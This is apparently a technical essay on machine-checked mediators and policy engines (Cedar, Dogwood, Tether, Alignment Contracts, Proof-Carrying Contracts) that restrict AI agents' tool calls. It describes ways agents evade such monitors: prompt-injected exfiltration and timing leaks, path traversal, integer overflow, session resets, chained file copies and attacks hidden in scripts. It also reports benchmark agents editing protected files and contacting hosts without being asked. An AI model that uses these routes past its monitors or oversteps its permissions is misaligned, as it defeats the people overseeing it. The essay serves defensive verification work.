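The specification adds about 8 days at the 2009 rate, and AI may not shorten that by much if people still have to review every line. This brings the total to about 160 to 514 person-days by the old methods and 12 to 78 with AI.

The upper part of the AI range is more realistic. The 20-fold and 40-fold savings come from a proof that a program has no run-time errors. Such a proof would show that a mediator won't crash, but not that it enforces its policy. With a fourfold saving, the total is 46 to 78 days, or roughly $40,000 to $70,000 at $200,000 per person-year. Computing costs add little, since Philipp's agents used only about €150 of computing for FrodoKEM and two other modules.

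The true figure could well be lower. A mediator in a memory-safe language would avoid much of the pointer reasoning that seL4 needed, and today's models are stronger than those behind the fourfold savings. Effort also probably grows faster than program size, because each invariant needs a proof for every operation, so scaling seL4's effort down in proportion to size gives too high an estimate. But handling requests in parallel or interpreting shell commands would make the proof harder, and a team new to verification would first have to learn the tools.

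Maintaining the proof may matter more than first writing it to a company that often adds tools. In Sergey's project, Claude handled proof repair and the routine cases in which a change leaves an invariant intact. Sergey still had to devise new proof strategies, and reasoning about calls between functions took two days. If repairing the proof after a major change to the mediator took 17% of the original proof effort, as it did when reply capabilities were added to seL4, it would take about 6 to 12 person-days.

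## Proving a mediator safe for every action a model can take

The central theorem about a mediator is that its policy holds after any sequence of requests, so the proof needs no information about the model making them. For a simple policy, the argument is only a few lines long. Several papers published since May 2026 contain machine-checked theorems of this form.

### The mediator as a state machine

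A mathematical description of a mediator has four parts:

- The state, s, is what the mediator remembers, such as the refunds it has allowed so far. It starts at a fixed value.
- An action, a, is one request from the model, consisting of a tool's name and arguments of the right types. A is the set of all possible actions.
- The decision is either "allow" or "refuse", and depends only on s and a.
- The effect is what the tool does if the mediator allows the action. The mediator then also updates its state. If it refuses, no tool runs and the state stays the same.

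The model is not part of this description. In the proof it is only a source of actions a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on, each of which may be any member of A. This is the arbitrary-model assumption, and it gives the theorem the following form:

> For every sequence of actions from A, the policy holds in every state the mediator reaches.

A real model produces one such sequence in each conversation. It may choose each action based on the mediator's earlier answers, because of an instruction hidden in a web page, or partly at random. The sequence still consists of members of A, so the theorem covers it. A specification of the model would only rule out some sequences. That would help if the theorem failed for those sequences, but it already holds for all of them.

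Some verification tools directly support the assumption that a model may take any action. Moon and Varshney use Dafny, a programming language with a built-in automatic prover, and declare the model as a method with no body. The declaration gives only the result's type, so the proof must hold for every value of that type. seL4's proof treats user programs in much the same way.

The assumption requires the model's output to be a member of A. A model produces text, so a parser has to turn that text into an action or reject it. Suppose the mediator read the amount "1.000" as one, but the payment service received the original text and read it as a thousand. The theorem would still be true, but the cap would not limit the payment. The mediator therefore has to pass on the action it checked rather than the original text. Moon and Varshney include the parser in their trusted base.

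### A payment mediator with a cap of 100

Suppose an agent may pay two suppliers, Printer and Courier, up to a total of 100. The mediator's state is a single number, spent, which starts at 0. The only action is pay(x, p), a request to pay the amount x to the payee p. The policy is:

> Allow pay(x, p) if x ≥ 0, p is Printer or Courier, and spent + x ≤ 100. Otherwise refuse.

When the mediator allows a payment, it adds x to spent.

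The claim is that spent never exceeds 100. The claim is true at the start, because spent is 0. Now suppose it is true after n requests, and the model makes one more.

- If the mediator refuses the request, spent does not change, so it is still at most 100.
- If the mediator allows the request, the amount x passed the check, so spent + x ≤ 100. The new value of spent is exactly spent + x, so it is at most 100.

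The claim is therefore true after n + 1 requests, and by induction after any number. A similar argument shows that every payment goes to Printer or Courier. Neither argument depends on why the model makes a request.

Here is a run with three requests:

| Request | Total if allowed | Decision | spent afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| pay(60, Printer) | 60 | Allow | 60 |
| pay(50, Courier) | 110 | Refuse | 60 |
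| pay(40, Courier) | 100 | Allow | 100 |

From then on, the mediator refuses every payment above zero. The theorem does not determine which payments succeed. If the model had requested the 50 first, the mediator would have allowed it, refused the 60 and allowed the 40.

The proof about `spent` never uses the condition `x ≥ 0`, so the theorem would still be true without it. But the model could then request `pay(−50, Printer)` followed by `pay(150, Courier)`. The mediator would allow both, leaving `spent` at 100. If the payment service ignored the negative request, 150 would have left the account. With the condition, `spent` can never fall, so no payment or group of payments can total more than 100.

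The state machine also handles one request at a time. If a program checked two payments of 60 simultaneously, both checks could read `spent` as 0, and both payments would go through. A proof about the program's code has to show that no other payment can be checked between one payment's check and its update to `spent`.

Finally, `spent` counts what the mediator has allowed, which may differ from what the account has lost. A payment can fail after the mediator allows it, or the network can lose the reply. *Agenra* (2026), a policy language for agents with a core proved in Lean, counts such an attempt against the quota even if nobody knows the outcome, and never reverses the entry. Under this rule the true total may be lower than `spent`, but it can be higher only if the payment service charges more than the mediator recorded, for example by adding a fee. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto,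 Rudi and Tassi, 2026) handles fees by recording an upper limit on the whole charge, so its guarantee depends on the service keeping to that limit.

### Which policies a mediator can enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out what a program can enforce if all it can do is watch another program's steps and stop it before a bad one. Firewalls, security kernels and reference monitors work this way. They do not know what the other program will do next, or what it would have done in different circumstances. Schneider derived three conditions that an enforceable policy must meet:

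1. The policy judges each run by itself, without comparing it with other runs.
2. If a partial run breaks the policy, no continuation can repair it. The program might stop at any point, so a monitor cannot let a violation stand in the hope that later steps will make up for it.
3. Every violation shows after a finite number of steps.

A policy that meets all three is a safety property. The payment cap is one, because any run that breaks it contains a particular payment that takes the total past 100. Another of Schneider's examples forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. A monitor needs only one bit of memory to enforce this rule, to record whether the program has read a file.

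Schneider's monitors shut down a program that is about to violate a policy, whereas a mediator usually refuses the call and lets the model try something else. Schneider concluded that letting monitors choose between the two responses does not allow them to enforce any more policies.

The mediator still cannot enforce some safety properties. Suppose a policy requires the agent to pay every invoice within 30 days. A violation occurs at a definite moment, when the thirtieth day ends without a payment, but the mediator cannot prevent it by refusing calls, because that does not stop time from passing. Schneider made the same point about a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. Basin and colleagues (2012) later refined the theory to distinguish between actions a monitor can prevent and actions it can only observe.

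### Why the theorem cannot guarantee a finished task

In one of Schneider's examples, a customer pays for a service. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else until it has provided the service, but the seller can still do nothing. No partial run proves that the service will never come, so "every payment leads to service" is not a safety property.

The calendar assistant in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* has the same problem, because it has to email every attendee after changing an event. A mediator can refuse all other actions until the assistant sends the email, but if the model stops after changing the event, the attendees never hear about it.

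A mediator that refuses everything would satisfy both theorems about payments, since `spent` would stay at 0 and no money would go to the wrong payee. Ruling out more runs never breaks a safety property, and Schneider describes the policy that allows nothing as the limiting case. An agent's developers therefore have to measure separately whether it completes its tasks. Ciliberto and colleagues recommend reporting completed tasks alongside violations and rejected calls, so that a system cannot score well by rejecting everything.

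A further theorem can rule out mediators that refuse too much. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) defines enforceable behaviour as both sound and transparent. Soundness means that only actions that comply with the policy get through, whatever the agent proposes. Transparency means that if everything the agent proposes complies, all of it gets through unchanged. A mediator that refuses everything is sound but not transparent. The payment mediator is transparent because it refuses a payment only when allowing it would break one of the three conditions.

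Even a transparent mediator cannot make a model propose the right actions. David and colleagues note that a monitor able to add its own actions can enforce some policies that are not safety properties. For instance, a mediator could send the email to the attendees itself if the assistant failed to. Its developers would then need to specify that part of the agent's job, which is feasible for a standard notice but not for most of what people want from an agent.

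### Policies that compare two runs

Non-interference, the kind of requirement in seL4's confidentiality theorem, means that any two runs that differ only in their secrets must look the same to an observer.

Suppose the agent has information showing whether its user plans to sell the business, and an attacker who controls Courier wants to find out. The agent pays Courier 40 if the answer is no and 41 if it is yes. Both payments are within the cap and go to an approved payee, so the mediator allows either one. The payment reveals the secret only because the amount would have been different in a run where the answer was different, and the mediator has no access to that other run.

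Refusing an action can even create a leak. When a monitor removes some of a program's possible runs, something visible in the remaining runs may depend on a secret. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, gives an example in which Alice approves the exact text of a reply, and the mediator lets the agent send one message with exactly that text. A malicious email tells the agent to send Alice's private data, and the model obeys just before it would have sent the reply. There are two cases:

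- The private data differ from the reply. The mediator refuses the injected message and then allows the planned one.
- The private data happen to be identical to the reply. The mediator allows the injected message, which uses up the approval, and refuses the planned one.

The attacker receives the same text once in either case, but one step earlier if the private data match. An attacker who can measure when the text arrives therefore learns whether the data match.

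A mediator can sometimes prevent a leak by enforcing a stricter safety property. If an agent may send nothing after it reads a file, its messages cannot reveal what was in the file. But this rule also stops the agent from sending a summary to the person who asked for one. Dongol points out that even non-interference is too strict for many useful agents. For example, an assistant that tells people when its user is free reveals private information on purpose.

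Dongol proposes a weaker standard called relative security. It compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and the same mediator but never obeys instructions in untrusted content. An attack counts as a leak only if it reveals something the attacker could not have learned from the reference agent. Dongol proved in Isabelle that a mediator can meet this standard by permanently withdrawing every tool an injected instruction could call, no later than when the agent first reads untrusted content. The theorem covers an attacker who sees the content and order of messages but not their timing.

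Dongol's theorem also restricts the model, unlike the theorem about the payment cap. Each injected instruction may cause only one call, and the model must obey on a schedule fixed in advance. The theorem does not cover a model that decides when to obey by looking at a secret or at the mediator's responses. It also does not cover an agent whose model chooses every call, because that agent has no fixed plan to serve as a reference. The assumption that the model can be arbitrary therefore does not automatically extend from safety properties to confidentiality. seL4 can guarantee confidentiality for almost any program because the kernel controls what each program can read, but a mediator that only checks outgoing calls does not control what information the model already has.

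### Containment Verification and PocketFlow

Moon and Varshney generalised the payment argument and applied it to an existing agent framework. Their soundness theorem concerns two state machines that accept the same actions. The abstract machine expresses the policy, and the concrete machine describes how the mediator operates. Each step also produces a boundary event, which represents the effect of the action, or the absence of any effect if the mediator refuses. The theorem has two conditions:

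1. Every step of the abstract machine satisfies the policy, whatever sequence of actions the machine receives.
2. The concrete machine refines the abstract one by forward simulation, where matching steps have the same action and corresponding events. If the abstract step satisfies the policy, the concrete step must satisfy it too.

Every step of the concrete machine therefore satisfies the policy, whatever model chooses the actions. By forward simulation, any concrete run has a matching abstract run. The first condition ensures that every step of the abstract run satisfies the policy, and the second transfers this result to the concrete run. For the payment mediator, the abstract state could be the total spent, while the concrete state is a ledger of the payments that add up to it.

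The theorem is about events inside the two machines. It extends to effects in the outside world only if mediation is complete, meaning that every effect the agent can cause corresponds to one of these events.

PocketFlow is a very small framework for building agents. A developer describes a workflow as a graph. Each node does one piece of work and returns a label, and a dispatch loop follows the edge with that label to the next node. Moon and Varshney verified this loop in Dafny for an interface with four types of action, and believe theirs is the first deductive verification of an agent framework. They proved three invariants:

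- Every file path in the record of reads is under the agent's workspace folder.
- Every tool in the record of calls is on a list of permitted tools.
- The number of steps never exceeds a set limit.

The formal version of the first invariant requires each path to start with the path of the workspace folder. If the workspace is /work, the path /work/../home/keys passes this test, although the two dots lead back out of the folder. The invariant therefore keeps the agent inside its workspace only if other code has already resolved such paths. David and colleagues define a path as being in standard form, so in their framework the software that describes each action to the monitor has to put paths into that form first.

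Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the PocketFlow code, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the specifications and proofs and repaired proofs that failed. Moon and Varshney normally withheld the implementation from the step that stated the safety property, so that the property could not simply describe what the code already did. For comparison, they also tried giving that step access.

They ran the system four times in all, on a file-reading agent and on an agent that retrieves documents to answer questions. Each run used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens, the small units of text that models process. Dafny checked each path through a workflow in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. It accepted all the final proofs, although in one case a proved property was vacuous. Proofs of this kind can therefore take little computation, but three simple invariants over a small loop are much easier to prove than the correctness of a kernel.

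Another limitation is that the theorem is about the concrete state machine in Dafny, while the deployed mediator is Python code that Dafny's compiler generates from the verified source. No proof covers the compiler or the Python interpreter, and the state machine leaves out concurrency, timing and hardware. Moon and Varshney tested the compiled program on a mix of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only the permitted ones.

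The paper compares this gap to seL4's assumption that the hardware works, but PocketFlow's gap is much wider. seL4's proof can extend to the machine code on supported processors, whereas PocketFlow's guarantee depends on a compiler, an interpreter and usually an entire conventional operating system.

### Alignment Contracts

David and colleagues designed their contracts for AI agents that test websites for security flaws. Such an agent has to attack the client's systems without attacking anyone else's. A contract's rules specify which targets are in scope, which effects the agent may or may not cause, how much of each resource it may use, and where it may send its findings. The monitor allows an effect only if that effect satisfies all these rules, given the effects already allowed.

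In their main example, a client permits tests on subdomains of example.com. The agent may make up to 10,000 web requests, using only GET and HEAD, the standard methods for retrieving information. It may send reports only to the operator's dashboard. One of the client's pages redirects the agent to a similar address, example-corp.com. The monitor allows the original request, because its target is in scope, but refuses the agent's attempt to follow the redirect. Another page contains hidden text that tells the agent to send its findings to an attacker's site. The monitor refuses that request too, without having to recognise the attack.

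Their enforcement theorem states that for every finite sequence of proposed effects, the sequence the monitor lets through satisfies the contract. The proof is by induction, with the same two cases as the payment proof, and Lean has checked it. The payment mediator enforces a simple contract of this kind, in which the approved payees are the scope, the budget is 100, and a payment of x costs x. Costs in this framework are natural numbers, so a negative payment cannot occur.

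Compared with Containment Verification, the theorem covers a much wider range of policies, including cumulative budgets for several resources. But it applies to a mathematical function, and David and colleagues leave the implementation of a monitor to others, whereas Moon and Varshney generate a program that runs. A company that wanted verified code to enforce a budget would need to combine the two approaches by proving that its code refines the monitor in the theorem.

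David and colleagues also explain why checking effects one at a time is easier than approving a tool in advance. If tools can run any computation, someone could build one that attempts a forbidden effect exactly when some other program finishes. A procedure that could always determine whether a tool would ever attempt the effect could then also determine whether any given program ever finishes, which is known to be impossible. The monitor avoids this problem because it only has to check the effects a tool attempts, so it can also constrain a model whose behaviour nobody can predict.

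The contracts have limits similar to those of Containment Verification. The monitor inspects the destination, method and size of a web request, but not the meaning of its contents. If the agent hid a password in an otherwise permitted request, the theorem would still hold. The theorem also does not cover the agent's intentions or information carried in the timing of requests.

Other recent theorems have the same general form. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) proves by induction that a set of security invariants holds throughout any finite run of an adversarial model, provided the monitor has complete mediation. Ciliberto and colleagues prove a stronger version, in which the agreed constraints hold at every instant, including while a tool is still running. They assume nothing about the agent, but they do assume that their models of the tools cover everything the tools can do.

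### The objection that the theorem is trivial

A critic could say that these theorems prove almost nothing. The monitor in *Alignment Contracts* allows an effect exactly when it satisfies the contract, so the allowed effects satisfy the contract by definition. The theorem assumes what is difficult to establish, which is that every effect passes through the mediator, that the mediator correctly identifies what each action does, and that the policy is the right one. Moon and Varshney themselves list three ways a deployed system could fail, and the proof assistant can detect only the first: the refinement proof could fail, an effect could bypass the mediator, or the policy could omit something important.

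The objection is right about the induction, and nobody should treat those few lines as evidence that a particular agent is safe. But proving that a program implements the policy is harder than proving the policy's consequences. For example, a programmer might store the payment mediator's amounts as 32-bit integers in Java, where numbers that are too large wrap around to negative ones. If spent is 60 and the model requests a payment of 2,147,483,647 to Printer, the computed total is −2,147,483,589, which is below 100, so the program allows the payment. The specification's integers do not wrap around, so an attempt to prove that the program refines the specification would fail and reveal the mistake. Many of the bugs that the refinement proof exposed in seL4's C code were just as simple.

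The payment cap is also unusually simple because the condition the mediator checks is almost the same as the property people want. Ciliberto and colleagues give the contrasting example of an autonomous car. It is easy to state that the car must not crash, but much harder to write rules for braking and steering that prevent every crash without forbidding safe manoeuvres. Proving that every action the rules permit keeps the car from crashing would not be trivial.

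Ciliberto and colleagues' own system gives part of this work to the agent. People write down the constraint, such as a travel budget of 2,000 euros including fees, and describe what each tool can do. For each call, the mediator generates a statement that the constraint will hold whatever the tool does within its description. The agent must prove this statement in Lean, and the call runs only if a small checker accepts the proof. The mediator therefore does not need a rule that can decide every case in advance. However, a safe call will not run if the agent cannot find a proof in time, and the researchers have not yet measured how often that happens.

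The theorem's main value is that its remaining assumptions are about ordinary software and not about the model. Engineers can justify such assumptions by, for example, inspecting a payment service or restricting a network connection. Ciliberto and colleagues add that engineers can do this once for a system, before anyone chooses an agent, and reuse the justification for every agent that runs under the same conditions.

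Moon and Varshney conclude that the guarantee does not weaken as models become more capable. This is correct if the assumptions are true, but if one is false, a more capable model is more likely to find and exploit the fault. OpenAI's scan of the Linux kernel showed how many exploitable flaws can go unnoticed, so the operators of a mediator on Linux cannot assume that later models will miss a bypass that today's models cannot find.

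## Policy engines with machine-checked proofs

The payment mediator's policy is part of its code. A company with many agents and tools would rather keep its rules separate, so that it can change them without rewriting the mediator. It can write them in a policy language and use a policy engine, a general program that reads the rules and decides each request. Several policy engines for agents now have machine-checked proofs, but the proofs establish quite different properties.

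### Engine correctness, policy properties and code match

Someone who calls a policy engine "verified" may be making any of these claims:

- Engine correctness: for every policy and every request, the engine gives the answer that the definition of the language requires.
- A policy property: one particular policy has some property its owner wants, such as never allowing a refund above the purchase price.
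- Code match: the program that actually runs behaves like the mathematical model in the proofs.

Each claim can be false while the other two are true. Suppose a shop permits refunds below 500 and forbids refunds on orders more than 90 days old, and the policy language gives prohibitions priority. Engine correctness would fail if the engine stopped at the first matching rule, because it could then allow a refund on an old order. If the policy's author forgot the rule about old orders, a correct engine would allow the same refund because the policy would lack the property the shop wanted. Code match failed, for example, in the payment program with 32-bit integers, because its totals wrapped around and the specification's totals did not.

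In seL4, the kernel is the engine and the distribution of capabilities is the policy. The refinement proofs establish both that the engine is correct and that its code matches the specification. The integrity theorem then establishes a property of the policy for any system whose access-control graph is well-formed.

### Cedar and AgentCore

Cedar is an open-source language that Amazon Web Services (AWS) developed for deciding who may do what. A Cedar policy set consists of "permit" and "forbid" rules. The engine refuses any request that no rule permits, and a "forbid" rule overrides every "permit" rule, so the order of the rules makes no difference. The language has no loops and keeps no record of earlier requests.

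AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a rule that lets an agent apply a bulk discount for Platinum customers who order at least 50 items, unless the order includes limited-edition or seasonal products. The customer's tier comes from a login token, which the model cannot alter. The quantity and product types come from the model's tool call, so the rule has to work whatever values the model supplies.

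*How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes two versions of the Cedar policy engine, a readable, executable model in Lean and the production engine in Rust. The developers proved key correctness and security properties of the model. They compare the two versions by differential random testing, in which a program generates inputs, runs both versions on them and reports any difference in the results. Where production code has no counterpart in the model, or no proof yet, they check stated properties on random inputs. The proofs and the differential tests both exposed subtle bugs before release.

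Cedar therefore has proofs about the model and tests that check whether the code matches it. Random tests would catch the 32-bit error only if the generator produced a large enough amount. Cedar's developers design their generators to reach as much of the code as possible, which reduces the risk of missing such an error but does not remove it. Unlike a proof about source code, testing runs the compiled program, so it can reveal compiler errors. It also means the developers do not need a second refinement proof like seL4's.

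The production engine is fast, which matters when every tool call has to wait for a decision. *Cedar* (2024) reports that, on three example applications, the engine was about 29 to 35 times faster than OpenFGA and 43 to 81 times faster than Rego, two other authorization languages.

Cedar's developers also built a tool that checks properties of particular policies. A Cedar decision depends only on the current request, so the tool can translate a policy into a formula, and an automatic solver can then reason about all possible requests at once. AWS gives several examples of mistakes it detects:

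- A rule requires a customer's tier to be Gold and Platinum at the same time, so it can never permit anything. The author meant "or".
- A rule permits a discount on orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100 items, which includes every order.
- One rule permits refunds under 100 for Gold customers, while another forbids refunds under 500 for Gold and Platinum customers. The prohibition wins, so the permission has no effect.
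- An exception used to block discounts on limited-edition products, and a new version blocks them only above 200 items. The added condition makes the rule look stricter, but an order of 73 limited-edition items, which the old version refused, now gets the discount.

The tool can find contradictions without a description of what the shop wants, but it cannot detect that a limit of 5,000 should have been 500. Comparing policy versions helps, because a company can check that a new policy allows nothing that an approved one refused.

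AgentCore is Amazon's service for running agents, and its gateway sits between an agent and the remote tools the agent uses. Before forwarding a tool call, the gateway submits the call and its arguments to Cedar. When an administrator attaches a set of policies, the service analyses the whole set and rejects the set if it contains a detected error. The gateway also omits from the agent's tool list any tool that the policies would refuse whatever the arguments. AWS presents this as an extra layer of protection, since a model cannot request a tool it has no information about. If a model produced the tool's name anyway, Cedar would still refuse the call.

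Cedar's proofs are about the policy language and do not cover the gateway software that turns a tool call into a Cedar request and sends the approved call to the tool.

### Dogwood and rules about earlier calls

Cedar alone cannot enforce the payment mediator's cap of 100. It always returns the same decision for the same request, so it must either allow every payment of 40 to Courier or refuse every one. The application could include the running total in each request, but then the cap would depend on the software that keeps that total.

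In August 2026, AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to earlier events. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*, the interpreter evaluates the condition about the past using a log of tool calls and their results. It adds the answer to the current request as an extra field, and Cedar makes the decision. A condition can depend on whether something happened within a certain period, how many times it happened, how many different values occurred, or the sum of a set of amounts.

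In one example from AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*, an agent may transfer money only to an account returned by an earlier balance lookup, so it cannot send money to an account number it invented. Another rule forbids any transfer that would bring the total for the last five minutes to 3,000 or more, so Dogwood allows two transfers of 1,000 but refuses a third within that time.

Whoever writes such a rule must choose carefully which events to count. Suppose the limit is 5,000 and three transfers of 2,000 arrive together. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three, because none has finished when the engine checks them, whereas adding up requests would lead the engine to refuse the third. The payment mediator had a similar problem when two payments of 60 arrived at once, but here the fault is in the policy, so a proof that the engine is correct would not reveal it.

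Totals and counts also apply only within one session, and the caller supplies the session's identifier. AWS warns that a caller can reset a count by starting a new session, so these limits are not a security control against a determined caller. If the agent can choose the identifier, the limits no longer hold under the arbitrary-model assumption, so something outside the agent's control would have to assign sessions.

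Cedar's automatic analysis does not support conditions about the past, and a policy set that contains one can no longer be analysed as a whole. According to InfoQ, this is why the developers made Dogwood a separate language instead of extending Cedar. A Cedar decision depends on the fields of one request, so the solver has a limited number of unknowns, but a Dogwood decision may depend on a log with any number of events. Showing that a total stays below its limit for every possible log requires an induction, like the one about spent, and automatic solvers often fail to find the invariant it needs.

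Dogwood also adds the log to the trusted base. Timestamps must be correct, events must be authentic, and the storage must not lose records. AgentCore supports the language, but AWS intends the open-source interpreter for experiments rather than production.

### Tether and the copied file

In November 2026, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published *Tether*, which describes a system for agents that run shell commands. The system has rules that depend on earlier actions, and proofs about those rules. It runs each command in an isolated, disposable layer over the file system and infers from the system calls what the command does. It describes the result using 11 kinds of abstract action, such as read, copy and upload. A policy engine written in Lean then allows or refuses these actions, and the command's changes become permanent only if the engine allows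 every action.

The engine uses information-flow labels. One scale runs from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret, and another has the values Trusted and Untrusted. To join two labels, the engine takes the more restrictive value on each scale. Its state has three parts:

- σ gives a label to each file and network address.
- T is the combined label of everything the agent has read.
- P records whether the agent is acting as an ordinary user or an administrator.

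The engine updates this state after each action it allows. Four of the rules are enough to follow the main example:

| Action | Update to the state |
|---|---|
| Read file f | T becomes the join of T and σ(f) |
| Write to file f | σ(f) becomes the join of σ(f) and T |
| Copy file f to file g | σ(g) becomes σ(f), joined with a label for g's folder |
| Upload file f | No change |

Suppose the file servers.csv holds a company's inventory and has the label Sensitive, while every other file is Public. The policy permits uploads to an outside website only for Public files. The agent runs three commands:

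| Command | Label of report.txt before | Decision | Label of report.txt afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload report.txt | Public | Allow | Public |
| Copy servers.csv to report.txt | Public | Allow | Sensitive |
| Upload report.txt | Sensitive | Refuse | Sensitive |

The two upload commands are identical, so an engine that checks only the current request must treat them the same way. Tether refuses the later one because the label of report.txt has changed.

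Copying the inventory does not change T, because the data move from one file to another without the agent seeing them. The agent can still upload other public files. If the agent displayed the inventory instead, T would become Sensitive, and the full policy, which checks T as well as the file's label, would refuse all uploads to outside websites.

The agent might try to hide the copy by using an intermediate file, tmp.csv. The label follows the data to tmp.csv and from there to report.txt, so the same rule blocks the upload however many copies the agent makes. Dogwood stores events rather than labels, so its rules must describe each possible path. If there are three ways to copy a file, a policy needs 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 patterns to cover every chain of up to four copies, and a chain of five would match none of them. A policy author could instead forbid the upload of any file written after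 a command read the inventory. That rule would catch every chain, but it would also block a status report copied from a public template.

Sistla and colleagues proved four properties of the engine in Lean, for every policy and every system of labels of this general kind:

- If a rule refuses an action, adding more rules cannot reverse the refusal.
- One policy can require another. If the required policy refuses an action, the combined policy refuses it too.
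- The order of the rules does not affect any decision.
- A refused action leaves the engine's state unchanged.

These properties follow fairly directly from the definition of the language, and none of them shows that a particular policy is safe. They help people who combine policies. For example, if a company makes every team's policy require a central one, no team can override the central policy by mistake.

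The proofs about a particular policy are more substantial. For their experiments, the researchers used a policy with 24 rules and proved seven invariants, which hold from any starting state and for any number of allowed actions:

1. If the agent starts without Secret data, it never reads any.
2. Once the agent has read Sensitive, Secret or Untrusted data, it cannot gain administrator privileges.
3. The agent cannot create, change or delete protected system files, apart from listed exceptions.
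4. Once the agent has read Sensitive, Secret or Untrusted data, it loses even those exceptions, except for cache files.
5. Secret data stay on the local network, and Sensitive data go only there or to the application's own services.
6. No data go to a host on the blocklist.
7. If the task has a list of permitted hosts, the agent can use the network only to reach those hosts, the local network and the application's services.

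The formal statements about reading secrets and sending data out define where the data go without using the labels, so the proof has to show that the labels track the data correctly. If the rule for copying did not pass on a label, the agent could copy a secret to a public file and read it there, and the proof would fail.

A language model writes each proof by induction, and Lean checks it. If the property is false, the model looks for a sequence of actions that breaks it. Tether can therefore prove properties of rules that depend on history, which Cedar's automatic analysis cannot do. The search may end with neither a proof nor a counterexample.

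In Tether's prototype, Lean runs the same definitions that the proofs are about, so nobody has to compare a separate production engine with the model. The researchers suggest a faster version could use Rust and differential testing, as Cedar does. The trusted base still includes Lean's compiler and runtime, the operating system, and the code that infers actions from system calls, which has tests but no proof.

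### Tether's results and their scope

Sistla and colleagues tested Tether on recorded runs from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. In the harmless runs, an agent did only its assigned system administration or software task. In the harmful runs, it also pursued an adversarial goal. The researchers compared Tether with Auto Mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code in which a language model judges each proposed command.

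| Monitor | Harmful runs blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode, default settings | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode, with Tether's policy as text | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

When its instructions included Tether's policy, Auto Mode blocked fewer harmless runs than Tether did but missed more than a tenth of the attacks. It also failed to detect attacks hidden inside scripts, whose behaviour is not visible in the command.

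Tether blocked 74 harmless runs. In 50 of them, the agent had edited a protected file without being asked to, and in 7 it had contacted a host that the task did not mention. Blocking these 57 runs followed the policy. The other 17 involved opening secret files, often because the agent searched an entire disk. Tether could detect that the search program had opened those files, but not whether the agent used their contents.

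The table includes only runs in which every action ran in the foreground and Tether could capture and model it. This excludes runs that used background processes or databases. The researchers also excluded runs that they could not replay or whose outside services they could not imitate. A stricter policy can block background processes and databases, but it would also stop agents that need them for legitimate work.

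There are other attacks that no formal monitor of this kind can detect. An agent with permission to edit a program can insert malicious code using system calls that look the same as those for good code. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 22.1% of LinuxArena runs require a judgement about content. They do not make clear whether these are shares of all runs or only of those outside the main test. The perfect score therefore applies to attacks that Tether can model, and is not an estimate of how many attacks it would stop in use.

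The figure may also be higher than 4.7% on new tasks, because the researchers refined the policy using runs from the benchmarks. Adversarial testing exposed some gaps in the unproved part of Tether, and the researchers then fixed them.

### Proof-Carrying Contracts

Cedar, Dogwood and Tether decide whether to allow a call by evaluating rules. Proof-Carrying Contracts (Ciliberto et al., October 2026) instead requires the agent to prove that each call is safe, and the mediator only checks the proof.

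A contract contains a condition C that must always hold. Each tool has a model D, which lists the states that a call might lead to, including states while the call is still running. The agent can see only part of the current state, its view v. Before a call runs, the agent has to prove this statement:

> For every state that satisfies C and matches v, D allows at least one result of the call, and every result that D allows satisfies C.

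Suppose C requires spent to be at most 100, and the agent can see that spent is 60. For a payment of 40, D allows values of spent from 60 to 100, so the proof is a line of arithmetic. For a payment of 50, D also allows 110, so the statement is false, no valid proof exists, and the payment cannot run. D must allow at least one result because otherwise a call that the model did not cover would pass automatically, since there would be no results to check.

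The world may change while the agent looks for a proof. The mediator regularly performs its own control steps, such as checking a deadline. The agent can prove that its call will still be safe after up to a chosen number of these steps. If more steps pass before the call is ready to run, the agent needs a new proof.

A contract can also cover matters that no formula can define. In the researchers' travel example, an agent may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7. The agent works for an agency that earns commission from one hotel. When the agent tries to book that hotel without a rating, the mediator rejects the call. A language model that both parties chose in advance then rates the hotel 5, and asking again returns the same rating. The agent then successfully books another hotel, rated 8. The mediator never has to detect the conflict of interest. However, the contract guarantees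 only that the recorded rating is high enough, so the agent could still book a bad hotel if the model overrates it.

Ciliberto and colleagues formalised in Lean their theorem that C holds throughout the contract. It has four assumptions:

- The proof checker accepts only valid proofs.
- The tool models include every state that a real call can reach.
- The contract starts in a state that satisfies C, and the mediator's own control steps preserve C.
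- The running program follows the published algorithm.

The last assumption is that the code matches its specification, which seL4's refinement proofs established for the kernel. Of the other claims, the engine's correctness depends mainly on the proof checker, because the engine has little to evaluate. Nobody has to prove a policy property in advance, because the agent proves that each call preserves C when it makes the call.

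### VeriGuard, FORGE and L3M

Before deployment, VeriGuard clarifies what the user wants, generates a policy, and then tests and formally verifies the policy against safety specifications, revising it until it passes. When the agent runs, a monitor checks each proposed action against the finished policy. The verification shows that the policy meets the specifications, but it does not show that the monitor applies the policy correctly.

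*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, which enforces rules written in Datalog, a language originally designed for querying databases. FORGE records which messages and tool results could have influenced each action. A rule can, for example, block an email to an outsider if both an untrusted document and a sensitive file could have influenced it. Datalog rules can refer to themselves, so a single rule can follow influence through any number of steps, as Tether's labels do.

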